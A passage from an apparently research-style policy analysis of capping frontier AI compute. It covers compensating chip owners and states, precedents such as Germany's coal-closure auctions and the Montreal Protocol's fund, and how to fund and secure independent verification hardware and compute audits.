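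Broadcom, a supplier that gains when customers install more of these chips, protects $30 billion of the chip loans against a default by Anthropic. Lenders receive 5.75% interest on the largest protected part and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't protect. A lender who expected to recover nothing after a default and cared only about the average return would accept the extra 2.75 points if the default risk were about 2.5% a year. That risk would have to include every cause of default, from a failed product to a new law. According to Epoch AI, lenders can learn little about regulation, technology or competition from Anthropic's short record.

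So the lenders don't seem to have thought it likely that a cap would soon stop Anthropic from paying. They may still have expected a cap, because under most proposals Anthropic could go on serving customers, and a limit on the number of chips would raise the value of the chips that lenders can claim if Anthropic defaults. Shareholders have more to lose from a ban on frontier training, since they get only what is left after the lenders are paid.

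Broadcom's guarantee is also a private substitute for the insurance that Shavell couldn't find. Epoch AI mentions no exception for a default caused by a new law. But a cap severe enough to stop Anthropic from paying would probably also reduce Broadcom's sales, so Broadcom might be less able to honor the guarantee when lenders most needed it.

A dispute in Hill County, Texas, briefly raised the question of whether an American government must pay for stopping a data centre. In May 2026 the county's commissioners voted 3–2 to halt new data centre construction outside its towns for up to a year. The developer RCM Hill sued on 27 May. According to Lakelander's *Developer sues over data center moratorium* (2026), the company had spent 16 months and more than $1 million securing about 800 acres, and it warned that the county could owe more than $100 million.

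The National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026) sets out RCM Hill's claims. RCM Hill argued that a Texas county has no power to impose a moratorium. It also argued that the county had taken its property without paying, either because its rights to buy the land had lost all economic use or because the moratorium had destroyed the expectations on which it had based its investment. Courts judge claims about investment expectations under the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 Supreme Court case.

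*Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026) reported that the commissioners repealed the moratorium on 4 June and replaced it with a checklist for developers. The company then dropped the suit, so no court decided the dispute. *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U turn by Hill County* (KXXV) reported that the county paid $100,000 towards the company's legal fees. The National Law Review considered the county's lack of authority perhaps the developers' strongest argument, but that argument would not help them against a cap passed by Congress.

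A legal claim can far exceed what the incentive argument supports. Developers would still look for sites if they expected to recover their spending plus a normal return, which in this case would have been little more than $1 million. If counties had to pay $100 million for stopping a project at that stage, developers, like Kaplow's company on the flood plain, would have reason to buy cheap rights to land wherever they expected a ban.

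Lawyers already treat such bans as a risk to plan for. The National Law Review advises developers to state in their contracts who owns any claim for government compensation. It also tells foreign investors that investment treaties may protect them better than domestic law if they arrange their investment before a dispute is foreseeable. A government that refused to compensate its own companies for a cap might still have to pay some foreign ones.

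### How to detect a spillover

Hill County's experience can't show whether other industries would be deterred. Its chief official, Judge Shane Brassell, told Goldenstein that some less desirable projects had left the county during the moratorium, but that was part of its purpose. The commissioners were also resisting solar projects, so a solar company might have stayed away because of that resistance rather than the moratorium.

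A global cap would provide a better test if only some countries compensated chip owners. Researchers could compare what companies outside AI pay to borrow in each group of countries, before and after the cap. The gap between interest rates on 30-year and 5-year loans would be especially useful, since fear of seizure should raise long-term rates more. A before-and-after comparison within one country would be misleading, because a cap that stopped data centre construction would free a lot of money for other borrowers and might lower their interest rates.

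The comparison should also separate industries by how likely they are to produce a hazard. If only companies that make synthetic DNA had to pay more, investors would have learned that governments restrict dangerous technologies, and Kaplow would welcome their caution. If water companies and railways also had to pay more, that would support the credibility argument.

Even a small drop in investment elsewhere could make refusing to pay the more expensive choice. Compensating the owners of 10 million year-old chips at $15,600 each would cost $156 billion. Most of that is a transfer from taxpayers to owners, but if raising taxes wastes 20 cents on the dollar, society loses about $31 billion. Suppose other industries would otherwise invest $10 trillion, and each dollar invested brings society ten cents more than it costs. Refusing to pay would then cost society more than paying if it deterred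 more than about $310 billion of that investment, or 3%. The threshold would be higher if compensation also led companies to overbuild before the next restriction.

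## Paying owners and states to accept the cap

Payment might also persuade a state to sign a treaty, or an owner to declare its chips honestly or close a site. These actions don't add capacity, so the argument for paying doesn't depend on a need for more capacity, which a cap removes, but it does require evidence that the recipient would refuse without the payment.

### What it takes to bring a party in

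Let L be what a party loses by joining, S the safety it gains because it joined, and P the payment. The party joins if

P + S > L

The payment therefore has to exceed L − S, and a party whose S is larger than its L needs no payment. Both L and S are measured relative to the party's best alternative to joining. Past spending on chips matters only if those chips would earn more outside the cap than under it.

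Suppose country A has spent $300 billion on AI hardware and country B has spent $100 billion, and the cap takes effect only if both join. B would lose $20 billion under the cap and values the added safety at $10 billion, so it needs $10 billion in compensation to join. The compensation A needs depends on its circumstances.

| Country A's position | Loss from joining | Value of added safety | Payment needed |
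|---|---|---|---|
| Sees little danger | $60 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Fears the hazard | $60 billion | $80 billion | None |
| Sees little danger, but can move its chips to permitted work | $8 billion | $10 billion | None |

In the first row, the largest investor needs the largest payment, and the two countries can't fund it because together they lose more than they gain. In the second row, A gains $20 billion, so it could pay B the necessary $10 billion and still be better off. But B may hold out for nearly $20 billion, and B has a reason to hide how much it fears the hazard.

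A can also make refusal more expensive. If A can deny B new chips, and this would cost B $15 billion, then joining costs B only $5 billion more than refusing. B values the safety at more than that, so it no longer needs a payment. Small countries are harder to win over with appeals to safety. A country whose refusal would barely weaken the cap gets almost all the safety without joining, so its S is close to zero.

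A government can impose a cap on its own companies without their consent, but paying them would reduce lawsuits, lobbying and the hiding of chips. Some companies may accept a cap without payment. The blog Continuations argues that a negotiated pause would let revenue catch up with capability while spending on hardware fell, leaving every participant better off than in an unrestrained race. If so, companies mainly need assurance that their rivals will stop too, which enforcement can provide. But the blog also predicts that a slowdown will trigger a fall in the stock market, so shareholders may be harder to persuade.

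### What AI proposals offer

Proposals for an international agreement mostly offer states benefits other than money. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would deny chips to non-members. It would attract states with security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed uses, and reserve economic sanctions for those that still refused to join. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving.

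*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies on the same inducement. Its Secure Chips Agreement would let a country import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Within a country, a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. Belfield thinks suppliers could enforce this because the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one, where each export-controlled good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

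The model for compensating states is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI proposal, describes access to nuclear power as a sort of compensation for countries that agreed not to build the bomb. Access to chips should similarly compensate countries that import them. It offers much less to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or to China, which has a growing supply chain of its own. Those two countries would have to join mainly for safety.

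In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the inducements that researchers had proposed since 2023. They found three: joint research, a share in the benefits of AI, and trade. None of these would pay cash to chip owners. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising. Under one trade proposal, an international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest.

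The MIRI draft does suggest some payments, in an appendix on finding chips. Governments could buy chips outright, or subsidise electricity for owners who move theirs into a monitored facility. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. Scher and colleagues rate such programmes as very useful in domestic searches for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s and somewhat useful at 1,000, but give them no role at 10,000 or more. This fits the bargaining logic, because a government can find a huge data centre without its owner's help, while someone with 50 chips in a back room can refuse to cooperate by keeping quiet.

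If one in fifty of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips sat in such small clusters, buying those chips at $31,000 each would cost about $12.5 billion. Repaying the whole industry would cost far more. Phillips Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, put the biggest American technology companies' spending on compute clusters at about $670 billion in a single year.

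Researchers could also undermine a cap by working for someone it doesn't cover. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. They estimate that top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers. Paying each $1 million a year to work on something else would cost $5 billion, less than 1% of that year's spending on clusters.

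### Coal plants

Germany has paid owners to retire working coal plants. A 2020 law required the country to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038. Owners of hard-coal plants, and later of small lignite (brown coal) plants, could bid for compensation in reverse auctions, in which sellers compete by asking for less. Each winner received the sum it had asked for, and the law lowered the maximum bid over time. *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, 2022) examines the first four rounds, and *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023), from the German energy regulator Bundesnetzagentur, covers the last.

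| Round | Maximum bid per megawatt | Megawatts sought | Megawatts accepted | Winning bids per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | €165,000 | 4,000 | 4,788 | €6,047 to €150,000 |
| 2 (2021) | €155,000 | 1,500 | 1,514 | €0 to €59,000 |
| 3 (2021) | €155,000 | 2,480 | 2,132 | up to €155,000 |
| 4 (2021) | €116,000 | 433 | 533 | €75,000 to €116,000 |
| 7 (2023) | €89,000 | 542 | 280 | €45,000 to €85,200 |

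Competition kept prices down at first. In the second round, when owners weren't sure there would be a third, at least one offered to close for nothing. The third round attracted too few bids, so even owners who asked for the maximum got it, and the average price rose to about €102,800 per megawatt, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). From the fifth round, if bids fell short, the regulator could order the oldest plants to stop burning coal without compensation. Over seven rounds, the auctions retired 41 facilities totaling about 10.7 gigawatts, and the regulator ordered three more, totaling 1.4 gigawatts, to stop burning coal without compensation. Owners won't be compensated for any later closures either.

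In the first round, the price had little to do with past investment. The government paid about €317 million, of which the energy company RWE received €216 million for two plants, or roughly €139,000 per megawatt. The other winners shared about €101 million. They included Vattenfall's 1,600-megawatt Moorburg plant, which therefore can't have received more than about €63,000 per megawatt. Moorburg had opened only in 2015, while one of RWE's plants dated from 1985. The government's own benchmark for investment in a coal plant was €1.5 million per megawatt, so Vattenfall accepted at most about 4% of that. Scott and colleagues think Vattenfall could have asked for considerably more and still won. Its owner, the Swedish state, may have pressed it to give up coal.

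Other policies made closure cheaper by making coal less profitable. The European carbon price rose from about €30 a tonne at the first auction to more than €80 in early 2022. Britain drove coal out with a carbon price alone and paid owners nothing. Scott and colleagues attribute the difference to Britain's weaker unions, utilities and heavy industry. German owners also had strong constitutional protection, so they could have rejected a deal and sued, and they might have won. Germany's earlier exit from nuclear power had ended in settlements of more than €2.4 billion.

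Germany negotiated compensation for large lignite plants because two owners dominated the sector and an auction between them would not have been competitive. RWE was to get €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion, and the government published no formula for either sum. Frontier AI looks more like lignite than hard coal, because a handful of giant companies would have little reason to underbid one another in an auction. An auction could still work for thousands of small chip owners.

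### Tobacco quotas and refrigerants

From the 1930s the US government limited how much tobacco farmers could sell by attaching quotas to farmland. In 2004 Congress abolished the system and agreed to pay quota owners $7 and growers $3 for each pound of quota, spread over ten years. The buyout cost about $9.6 billion, funded by levies on tobacco manufacturers and importers. The number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007.

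This buyout is weak evidence that payment can close an industry, because it won consent to end a restriction and left recipients free to keep growing tobacco. It is more useful as a warning about free permits, because the government had created the quotas itself and decades later had to arrange billions in compensation to get rid of them. If governments give away compute permits, they may also have to pay compensation when they want to tighten the cap.

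The closest precedent for paying states to accept a cap is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and that substitutes cost more. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. Both soon did, and every other UN member eventually joined too. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

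The fund pays only the extra cost of switching, such as converting a refrigerator factory. In 1999 it promised China $150 million to shut down its production of chemicals called CFCs over ten years, and released the money in yearly instalments after checking that production had fallen as planned. China ended almost all of this production in 2007, ahead of schedule. Even so, in 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one CFC, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A factory that someone has paid to close can reopen elsewhere, so inspections have to continue after the payments end.

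Money was only one reason that countries joined the Montreal Protocol. The protocol also restricted trade with non-members, much as AI proposals would restrict trade in chips. Substitutes for CFCs turned out to be fairly cheap, and they let countries keep using refrigerators. No substitute exists for a more capable AI system, so a country that wants one would lose more by joining a compute cap and could need a much larger payment.

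### Payments that enlarged the problem

Governments have often bought fishing boats to shrink fleets that catch too much. Clark, Munro and Sumaila, in *Subsidies, Buybacks, and Sustainable Fisheries* (2005), showed in a theoretical model that this can backfire if owners expect the buyout. Suppose a boat costs $1 million, will earn $800,000 over running costs and will then sell for $100,000 as scrap, so nobody will build it. If owners expect the government to buy it for $400,000 instead, the same boat brings in $1.2 million. Owners will then keep adding boats until crowding uses up the extra profit, and the government will pay to remove boats that were built only because owners expected the buyout.

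The coal auctions may have had a milder effect of this kind. Keeping a coal plant ready to run costs €30,000 to €50,000 per megawatt a year, so an owner who hoped for €100,000 could afford to keep a loss-making plant open for another year or two. Scott and colleagues suspect that a few did, though they consider the strategy risky and probably not the usual one. They also note that each closure made electricity scarcer and the remaining plants more valuable, which gave their owners a reason to ask for more. Chip owners would also ask for more if a buyout raised the rent on the chips still running.

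The worst case involved HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as waste when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, factories in developing countries earned carbon credits for burning this waste. A tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at €10 a credit, burning it brought in €117,000, many times the cost of doing so. A factory whose HFC-23 waste came to 3% of its refrigerant output earned about €3,500 in credits for each tonne of refrigerant, more than the refrigerant would sell for. In 2007 the legal scholar Michael Wara estimated that these credits would cost buyers €4.7 billion, although paying directly for the equipment would have cost less than €100 million.

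The scheme's rules were meant to prevent abuse by crediting only factories already operating, up to their past output. Russian factories earned credits under a sister scheme, where some of those limits later lapsed. Schneider and Kollmuss found in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015) that the factories then generated more waste gas than ever before. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

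MIRI's offer to buy broken chips could create the same problem on a small scale. If a government paid $5,000 for a broken H100 that scrap dealers sold for $1,000, traders would import broken chips from abroad. If it paid more for a broken chip than an old working chip could earn, owners would break their old chips.

### How to buy chips without attracting more

A buyout is safest when nobody can create another unit to sell. The MIRI draft would have countries register the serial numbers of chips in all but the smallest clusters within 120 days. A government could close that list and pay once for each chip on it, with a baseline date early enough that nobody had bought chips to collect the payment. It should also announce that there will be no second buyout. That promise was easy to believe in the tobacco programme, which abolished the quotas, but it isn't credible when a fishing authority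 leaves the fishery open to new boats.

An auction with a falling maximum price would reveal which small owners will sell cheaply. The maximum has to fall by more than a chip earns in the meantime, or owners will gain by waiting. Suppose an old chip brings in $3,000 a year after running costs and the maximum is $10,000. If the maximum drops to $8,000 the next year, an owner who waits collects $11,000 in all. If it drops to $6,000, waiting brings only $9,000. A final date after which the government orders closure without payment gives owners another reason to sell early, as it did in Germany.

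Governments should also choose carefully how they rank bids. Germany ranked them by the carbon dioxide that each megawatt had recently emitted. This favoured modern plants, which ran for more hours and made up almost 60% of the capacity that closed in the first round. Older and dirtier plants then ran more to fill the gap. A chip auction that paid for past use would likewise retire the busiest chips while idle ones took over their work. Paying for computing capacity, in H100-equivalents, avoids this.

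Owners and states should be paid only after they prove they have complied. For a destroyed chip, one payment against a certificate of destruction is enough, because the chip can't be used again. A state can break its promise to obey a cap after it has been paid, so yearly instalments suit that case better. Access to chips does too, because a country that depends on imported chips must replace them every few years, and it would have to keep complying to receive the next delivery.

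### Paying those who created the hazard

One objection is that these payments would reward companies that raced to build dangerous systems and give nothing to those that held back. A country might also start a frontier project so that it could be paid to stop, like the kidnapper in Cohen's example, who makes the ransom necessary.

Supporters of these payments can reply that a cap can't work if nobody joins. If $10 billion brings in a country that would otherwise build superintelligence, the people protected by the cap are better off, whatever the country deserves. This is a good argument for paying a party that would wreck the cap by refusing and that nobody can compel to join, but fewer parties meet both conditions than it might seem. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition in control of advanced chips, factories and cloud access could make a halt effective without every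 country's membership. If so, the coalition can refuse to pay most countries that demand money. A government can also legislate for its own companies, and needs to pay them only where the alternative is a lawsuit or a hidden cluster that would be worse than the payment.

Owners who gain from the cap could pay those who give up their chips, so the money need not come from the public either. Cigarette makers funded the tobacco buyout, and a tax on scarcity rent could fund this one. In the earlier example of 10 million chips that each rent for $20,000 a year, owners collect $121 billion a year in scarcity rent. A 10% tax on that rent would raise $12.1 billion in one year, nearly enough to buy the roughly 400,000 chips in small clusters at full price.

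## Rewarding verification

Paying a recipient to accept a cap achieves little unless somebody can check that the recipient complies. For much of what a cap would limit, nobody can yet check compliance well enough for rival governments to rely on the result. The argument for rewarding investment therefore applies in full to verification. Although a cap is meant to limit frontier compute, it increases the need for monitoring devices, inspectors and auditors, and investors will fund these only if they expect a normal return.

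Left to themselves, buyers would pay for too little verification. Suppose a device that would make a cap more reliable costs $30 million to develop and is worth $5 million to each of 100 countries. Together they would gain $500 million, but no country would spend $30 million to gain $5 million, and each would rather let the others pay. IFP, an American think tank, argues that no company in the industry has the mix of skills, resources and incentives to build verification hardware in time. It does see some private demand, because AI developers would gain from being able to prove what they had done, much as used-car sellers gained buyers' trust once cars had odometers.

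A cap would create much stronger private demand for verification. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require chips to stay off wherever inspectors couldn't verify their use, so owners would pay well for a device that let them switch their chips back on. But a company that waits for the cap to start work will deliver years too late, and if it starts now, it may never find a customer. Even if the cap comes, governments will be tempted to push the price down to the cost of manufacture, as with the patents in Kydland and Prescott's example. Both problems are reasons to promise a reward in advance.

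### What inspectors can't yet check

Verifying a chip's location is the closest to ready. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, even the higher server cost is 62 cents a chip a year. Nvidia is already developing such a system.

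Location checks on AI chips would cost chip companies so little that a subsidy is hardly necessary. Congress could require the checks and have the companies pay for them. The Chip Security Act, a bill that passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026, would do this for exported AI chips.

But a location check covers only chips that are installed and taking part. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. They consider finding hidden sites the weakest part of enforcement. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres matched only 15% of frontier chips to specific buildings. Funding better detection would therefore be more useful than funding another way to monitor a site that inspectors already visit.

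Proving what chips are used for is much further off. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Software can already tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates. But if 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, it flags 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, which inspectors must then tell apart.

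Two stronger methods, a tamper-resistant counter on each chip and a cryptographic record that proves how a model was trained, still need basic development. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that getting them into enough chips would take another four. He also warns that governments can easily impose hardware rules only while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and that this period may last no longer than the development work. If he is right, rewards for developing these methods would need to begin before the cap does.

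Experts disagree about whether the hardware can work between hostile states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* records estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are fairly optimistic, even though they assume difficult conditions such as fast algorithmic progress and military secrets on the same chips. They conclude that states can't verify compliance with rules about data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would put simple monitoring hardware inside each data centre and use a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, to analyse the records without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

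Progress since then has been partial. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to collect raw evidence from a cluster's network traffic without either side having to trust the other's chips. Somebody must still work out from that evidence whether the cluster followed the rules. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list the problems facing any such device, which must withstand tampering by a state, protect trade secrets and work with many chip and network designs.

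Audited reports of compute use require less invention. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, but Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Auditors also need agreed rules about what to count, such as whether a company that trains ten small models as experiments before training a large one must include the experiments in its total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) offers seven principles for settling such questions, meant to make the figures hard to game without discouraging companies from using compute to manage risks.

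### What funders spend now

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, offered between $2 million and $10 million in total for research on verification hardware. IFP proposes a public programme of about $30 million over three years to develop the hardware into a mature prototype and then hand it to industry.

By Carnegie's figure, the biggest American technology companies spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in a year, or $76 million an hour. They spend as much as Longview's upper figure in eight minutes and as much as IFP's three-year budget in less than half an hour.

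Public money for enforcement is larger but has many other uses. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Trump administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices American exports. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They favour methods that private companies can carry out alongside the agency, including outside audits, though no scheme yet exists to accredit the auditors.

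The comparison with chip spending doesn't show that verification research could use billions, since there may be few people able to do it. But if the optimists on the UN board's panel are right about the cost, a single government could pay for the development with a tiny part of its budget.

### Grants, prizes and promises to buy

Governments and charities can reward this work in several ways, which differ mainly in when the money arrives and who bears the loss if the work fails.

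| Instrument | When the funder pays | Who loses if the work fails | Best use in verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before or during the work | The funder | Methods that may prove impossible, such as proof of training |
| Prize | After a success | The competitors | Contests with a clear result, such as finding flaws in a device |
| Purchase contract | On delivery | The supplier | Things that suppliers can already provide, such as location servers and inspections |
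| Advance market commitment | On delivery of a product that doesn't exist yet | The developer | Devices that governments need in large numbers |

A funder that pays only for success has to pay more to make up for the risk of failure. A company that must spend $30 million and puts its chance of success at one in ten won't start unless success brings at least $300 million. If the chance is one in two, $60 million is enough. Experts are so divided on proof of use that many companies would be closer to the one-in-ten case. Grants should therefore come first for proof of use, because a working prototype makes any later promise to buy much cheaper.

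Prizes work well for testing devices because it is easy to judge whether an outside team has broken a security mechanism. Longview was willing to fund competitions of this kind. But the winner of a prize for building a device is paid for one working model and has no obligation to mass-produce it.

### The vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to it. Gavi, which funds vaccines for lower-income countries, launched the scheme with the World Bank and the donors in 2009.

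Under the terms in Gavi's *How it works*, an independent committee decided whether a vaccine met a published specification. Each manufacturer promised to supply a share of 200 million doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return received the same share of the $1.5 billion. A firm that offered 50 million doses a year was entitled to $375 million, or 75 cents for each of its 500 million promised doses. The extra money rewarded companies for building factories, and the price ceiling stopped them from charging more once the factories were built.

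After the first round of contracts, 70% of the fund remained. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* explains that Gavi held quantities back to encourage other companies to develop vaccines and compete. The scheme's supply contracts run through 2029, but it closed at the end of 2020. By the time it closed, Gavi had spent $3.3 billion of its own money on the vaccines, more than double the donors' pledge.

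The commitment's achievements are disputed. Its stated aim was to speed up the development, availability and uptake of the vaccines. Pfizer, one of the first suppliers, reports that its vaccines have reached 57 countries and helped protect an estimated 300 million children. MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, agrees that supply and availability grew. But it argues that the scheme did not accelerate research and was flawed from the start, because a vaccine against the disease already existed.

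Pfizer's and MSF's accounts are compatible. Pfizer's figures show how far the vaccines reached, but not how many children would have received them if Gavi had signed ordinary purchase contracts. MSF's objection is about invention, and the scheme is poor evidence that a promise to buy can lead to a new technology. It is better evidence that such a promise can persuade companies to build factories for a product they already know how to make. Verification hardware has not reached that stage, which is another reason to fund prototypes with grants.

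### A commitment for a verification device

Suppose grants have produced a promising prototype of a device that measures how much computing a server does and reports it securely. Each server holds eight chips and needs one device, so 10 million chips would need 1.25 million devices. A group of governments wants a company to finish the design and start production. The figures that follow are invented.

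The buyers are the governments, which sign a binding contract and place the money with a trustee, as the vaccine donors did with the World Bank's help. A company then doesn't have to guess whether the next government will keep the promise.

**Specification.** The contract describes what the device must do and leaves the design open. The device might have to measure computing to within 5%, fit existing servers, show clear signs of tampering and reveal nothing about the owner's models. If the specification requires a particular design, companies will stop looking for a better one.

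A laboratory that takes no money from bidders tests the device by running jobs of known size and comparing the device's readings with the true sizes. Separate teams earn a bonus for each serious flaw they find. Experts from each country that will rely on the device take part in the testing.

**Price and quantity.** The promised profit has to cover development, the chance of failure and the wait. Let D be the cost of development, s the chance of success, r the yearly return that investors need and t the years until delivery. If each device costs k to make and the governments promise to buy Q of them, the price P must satisfy

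s × (P − k) × Q ≥ D × (1 + r)^t

Suppose a device costs $100 million to develop (D), with a one in two chance of success (s), and that money is tied up for three years (t) at a 10% annual cost of capital (r). If each device then costs $400 to make (k) and the governments commit to buying 250,000 (Q), the price must be at least $1,465 or so per device, and the full order would cost them $366 million. If the company fails, they pay nothing. The contract could also require the winner to sell further devices at $500 each, similar to the $3.50 ceiling on vaccines. It could reserve part of the order for a second supplier.

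The benefit of the commitment could far exceed its price. The first 250,000 devices would cover 2 million chips. If a cap forced owners to keep those chips switched off until they could be verified, the owners would lose $15.8 billion a year at a rental of $7,900 a chip, or $43 million a day. The commitment would pay for itself if it brought the devices forward by nine days. If there is only a one in ten chance that a cap ever comes, the commitment would have to bring the devices forward by about 85 days.

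Governments are better placed than the supplier to bear the risk that no cap is adopted, because they decide whether to adopt one. If they paid only if they adopted a cap, a supplier that saw a 30% chance of one would need about $3,950 a device, and a supplier that saw a 10% chance would need about $11,000. Such a contract would also give the supplier a large stake in getting a cap adopted.

The contract doesn't have to commit buyers to 250,000 devices that nobody needs, though. It could pay $266 million, which covers development and the normal return, for a device that passes the tests, and add the $100 million for manufacture only if a cap is imposed. Without a cap, the commitment would in effect be a prize. The design might still be useful for enforcing export controls or, as IFP suggests, for protecting models from theft.

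### Disclosures that create work for auditors

A government can also increase demand for verification by changing what companies must report. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposes that AI companies regularly publish reports (VCAD) on how they divide their compute among research on better models, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures.

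In the procedure Larsen and Dean describe, a company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, the type of chip and the hours used. It converts the hours into a common unit and uses AI systems and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the totals with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capability. An auditor then verifies the report.

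The auditor has to establish that the jobs on known chips are what the company says they are, and that the company has no other chips. Lifland argues that almost every plan to slow AI depends on both, even plans that never mention compute. The exception is a plan that simply shuts the chips down. Suppose instead that a law makes companies wait 60 days before they use a new model for research. An inspector who can see only half of a company's chips can't tell whether the other half are already running the model.

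The method is not yet accurate enough for a strict cap. Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version couldn't verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misreport during one. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company that reports using 15% for research might be using 21%, and a government that wants to be sure research stays within 15% must set the limit at 9%. Better auditing would therefore also benefit companies by letting them use more of what the cap allows.

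If six large developers each reported every two weeks, auditors would have 156 reports a year to check. That is enough steady work for a firm to hire and train specialists without a subsidy, provided it expects the requirement to last. Reporting could also begin before there is a global cap. Larsen and Dean argue that if a company disclosed its compute this way, rivals and the public could trust its claim to be slowing down, which gives a cautious company its own reason to begin.

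Some demand for auditors has already appeared. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, and none of the five dated commitments mentions how companies use their compute. It may bring money into the profession without producing the evidence needed for a cap.

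### Who should pay the verifier

A reward for verification can end up paying for unreliable checks if the verifier gains from finding no violations. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's location system will rely on servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has the knowledge to build the system, but it earns around $30,000 from each chip it sells and could lose later orders if a check exposed a customer's violation. Governments could pay chip makers to build the feature, or require them to, and have somebody else run the servers and read the results. Independent servers are cheap, at $12.5 million a year or less.

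Auditors have a similar problem when the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Suppose an auditor earns $10 million a year from a company and expects four more years of work. Reporting a violation may lose it $40 million in future fees, while staying silent may carry a one-in-five chance of being caught. An auditor that cares only about money will report the violation only if the penalty for silence exceeds $200 million, which few auditing firms could pay.

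Removing the $40 million is easier. A regulator could collect a levy from developers, assign an auditor to each for a fixed term and pay the same fee whatever the auditor finds. Developers would still pay for the audits but could no longer choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. Larsen and Dean would instead make the company liable by putting the disclosures into financial reports, where a false statement has legal consequences. The chief executive and the board would then have reason to check the figures themselves.

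Auditors can depend on developers for computing as well as fees. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used credits paid for by OpenAI to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI processing. This doesn't show that METR was biased, but an evaluator that can't afford such sums will struggle to run an investigation that no developer wants to fund. A public budget for auditors' computing costs would make them somewhat more independent.

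Consultants who advise on the rules may also profit from them. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), Alvarez & Marsal's policy paper on exporting American AI securely, discloses that the firm is the government-approved security consultant for one of the chip deployments the paper cites. Some of its staff's earlier work contributed to another. The disclosure lets readers judge the advice for themselves, but a government writing a specification should also consult people who won't be bidding for the work.

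California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification can set rules on verifiers' skill and conflicts of interest, but it can't improve their methods. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Counting compute is at least a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe.

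Between rival countries, even a well-paid and certified auditor may not be enough, because neither China nor the United States is likely to accept the word of the other's firms. The UN board considers hardware especially attractive where the parties can't agree on an auditor. Both sides would still have to trust the device, which is a reason for the contract to require the winner to publish the design, so that each government's engineers can examine it and test samples they choose. Companies would charge more to give up their secrets, but the higher price would be worth paying for this purpose.

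## Rewarding safety work

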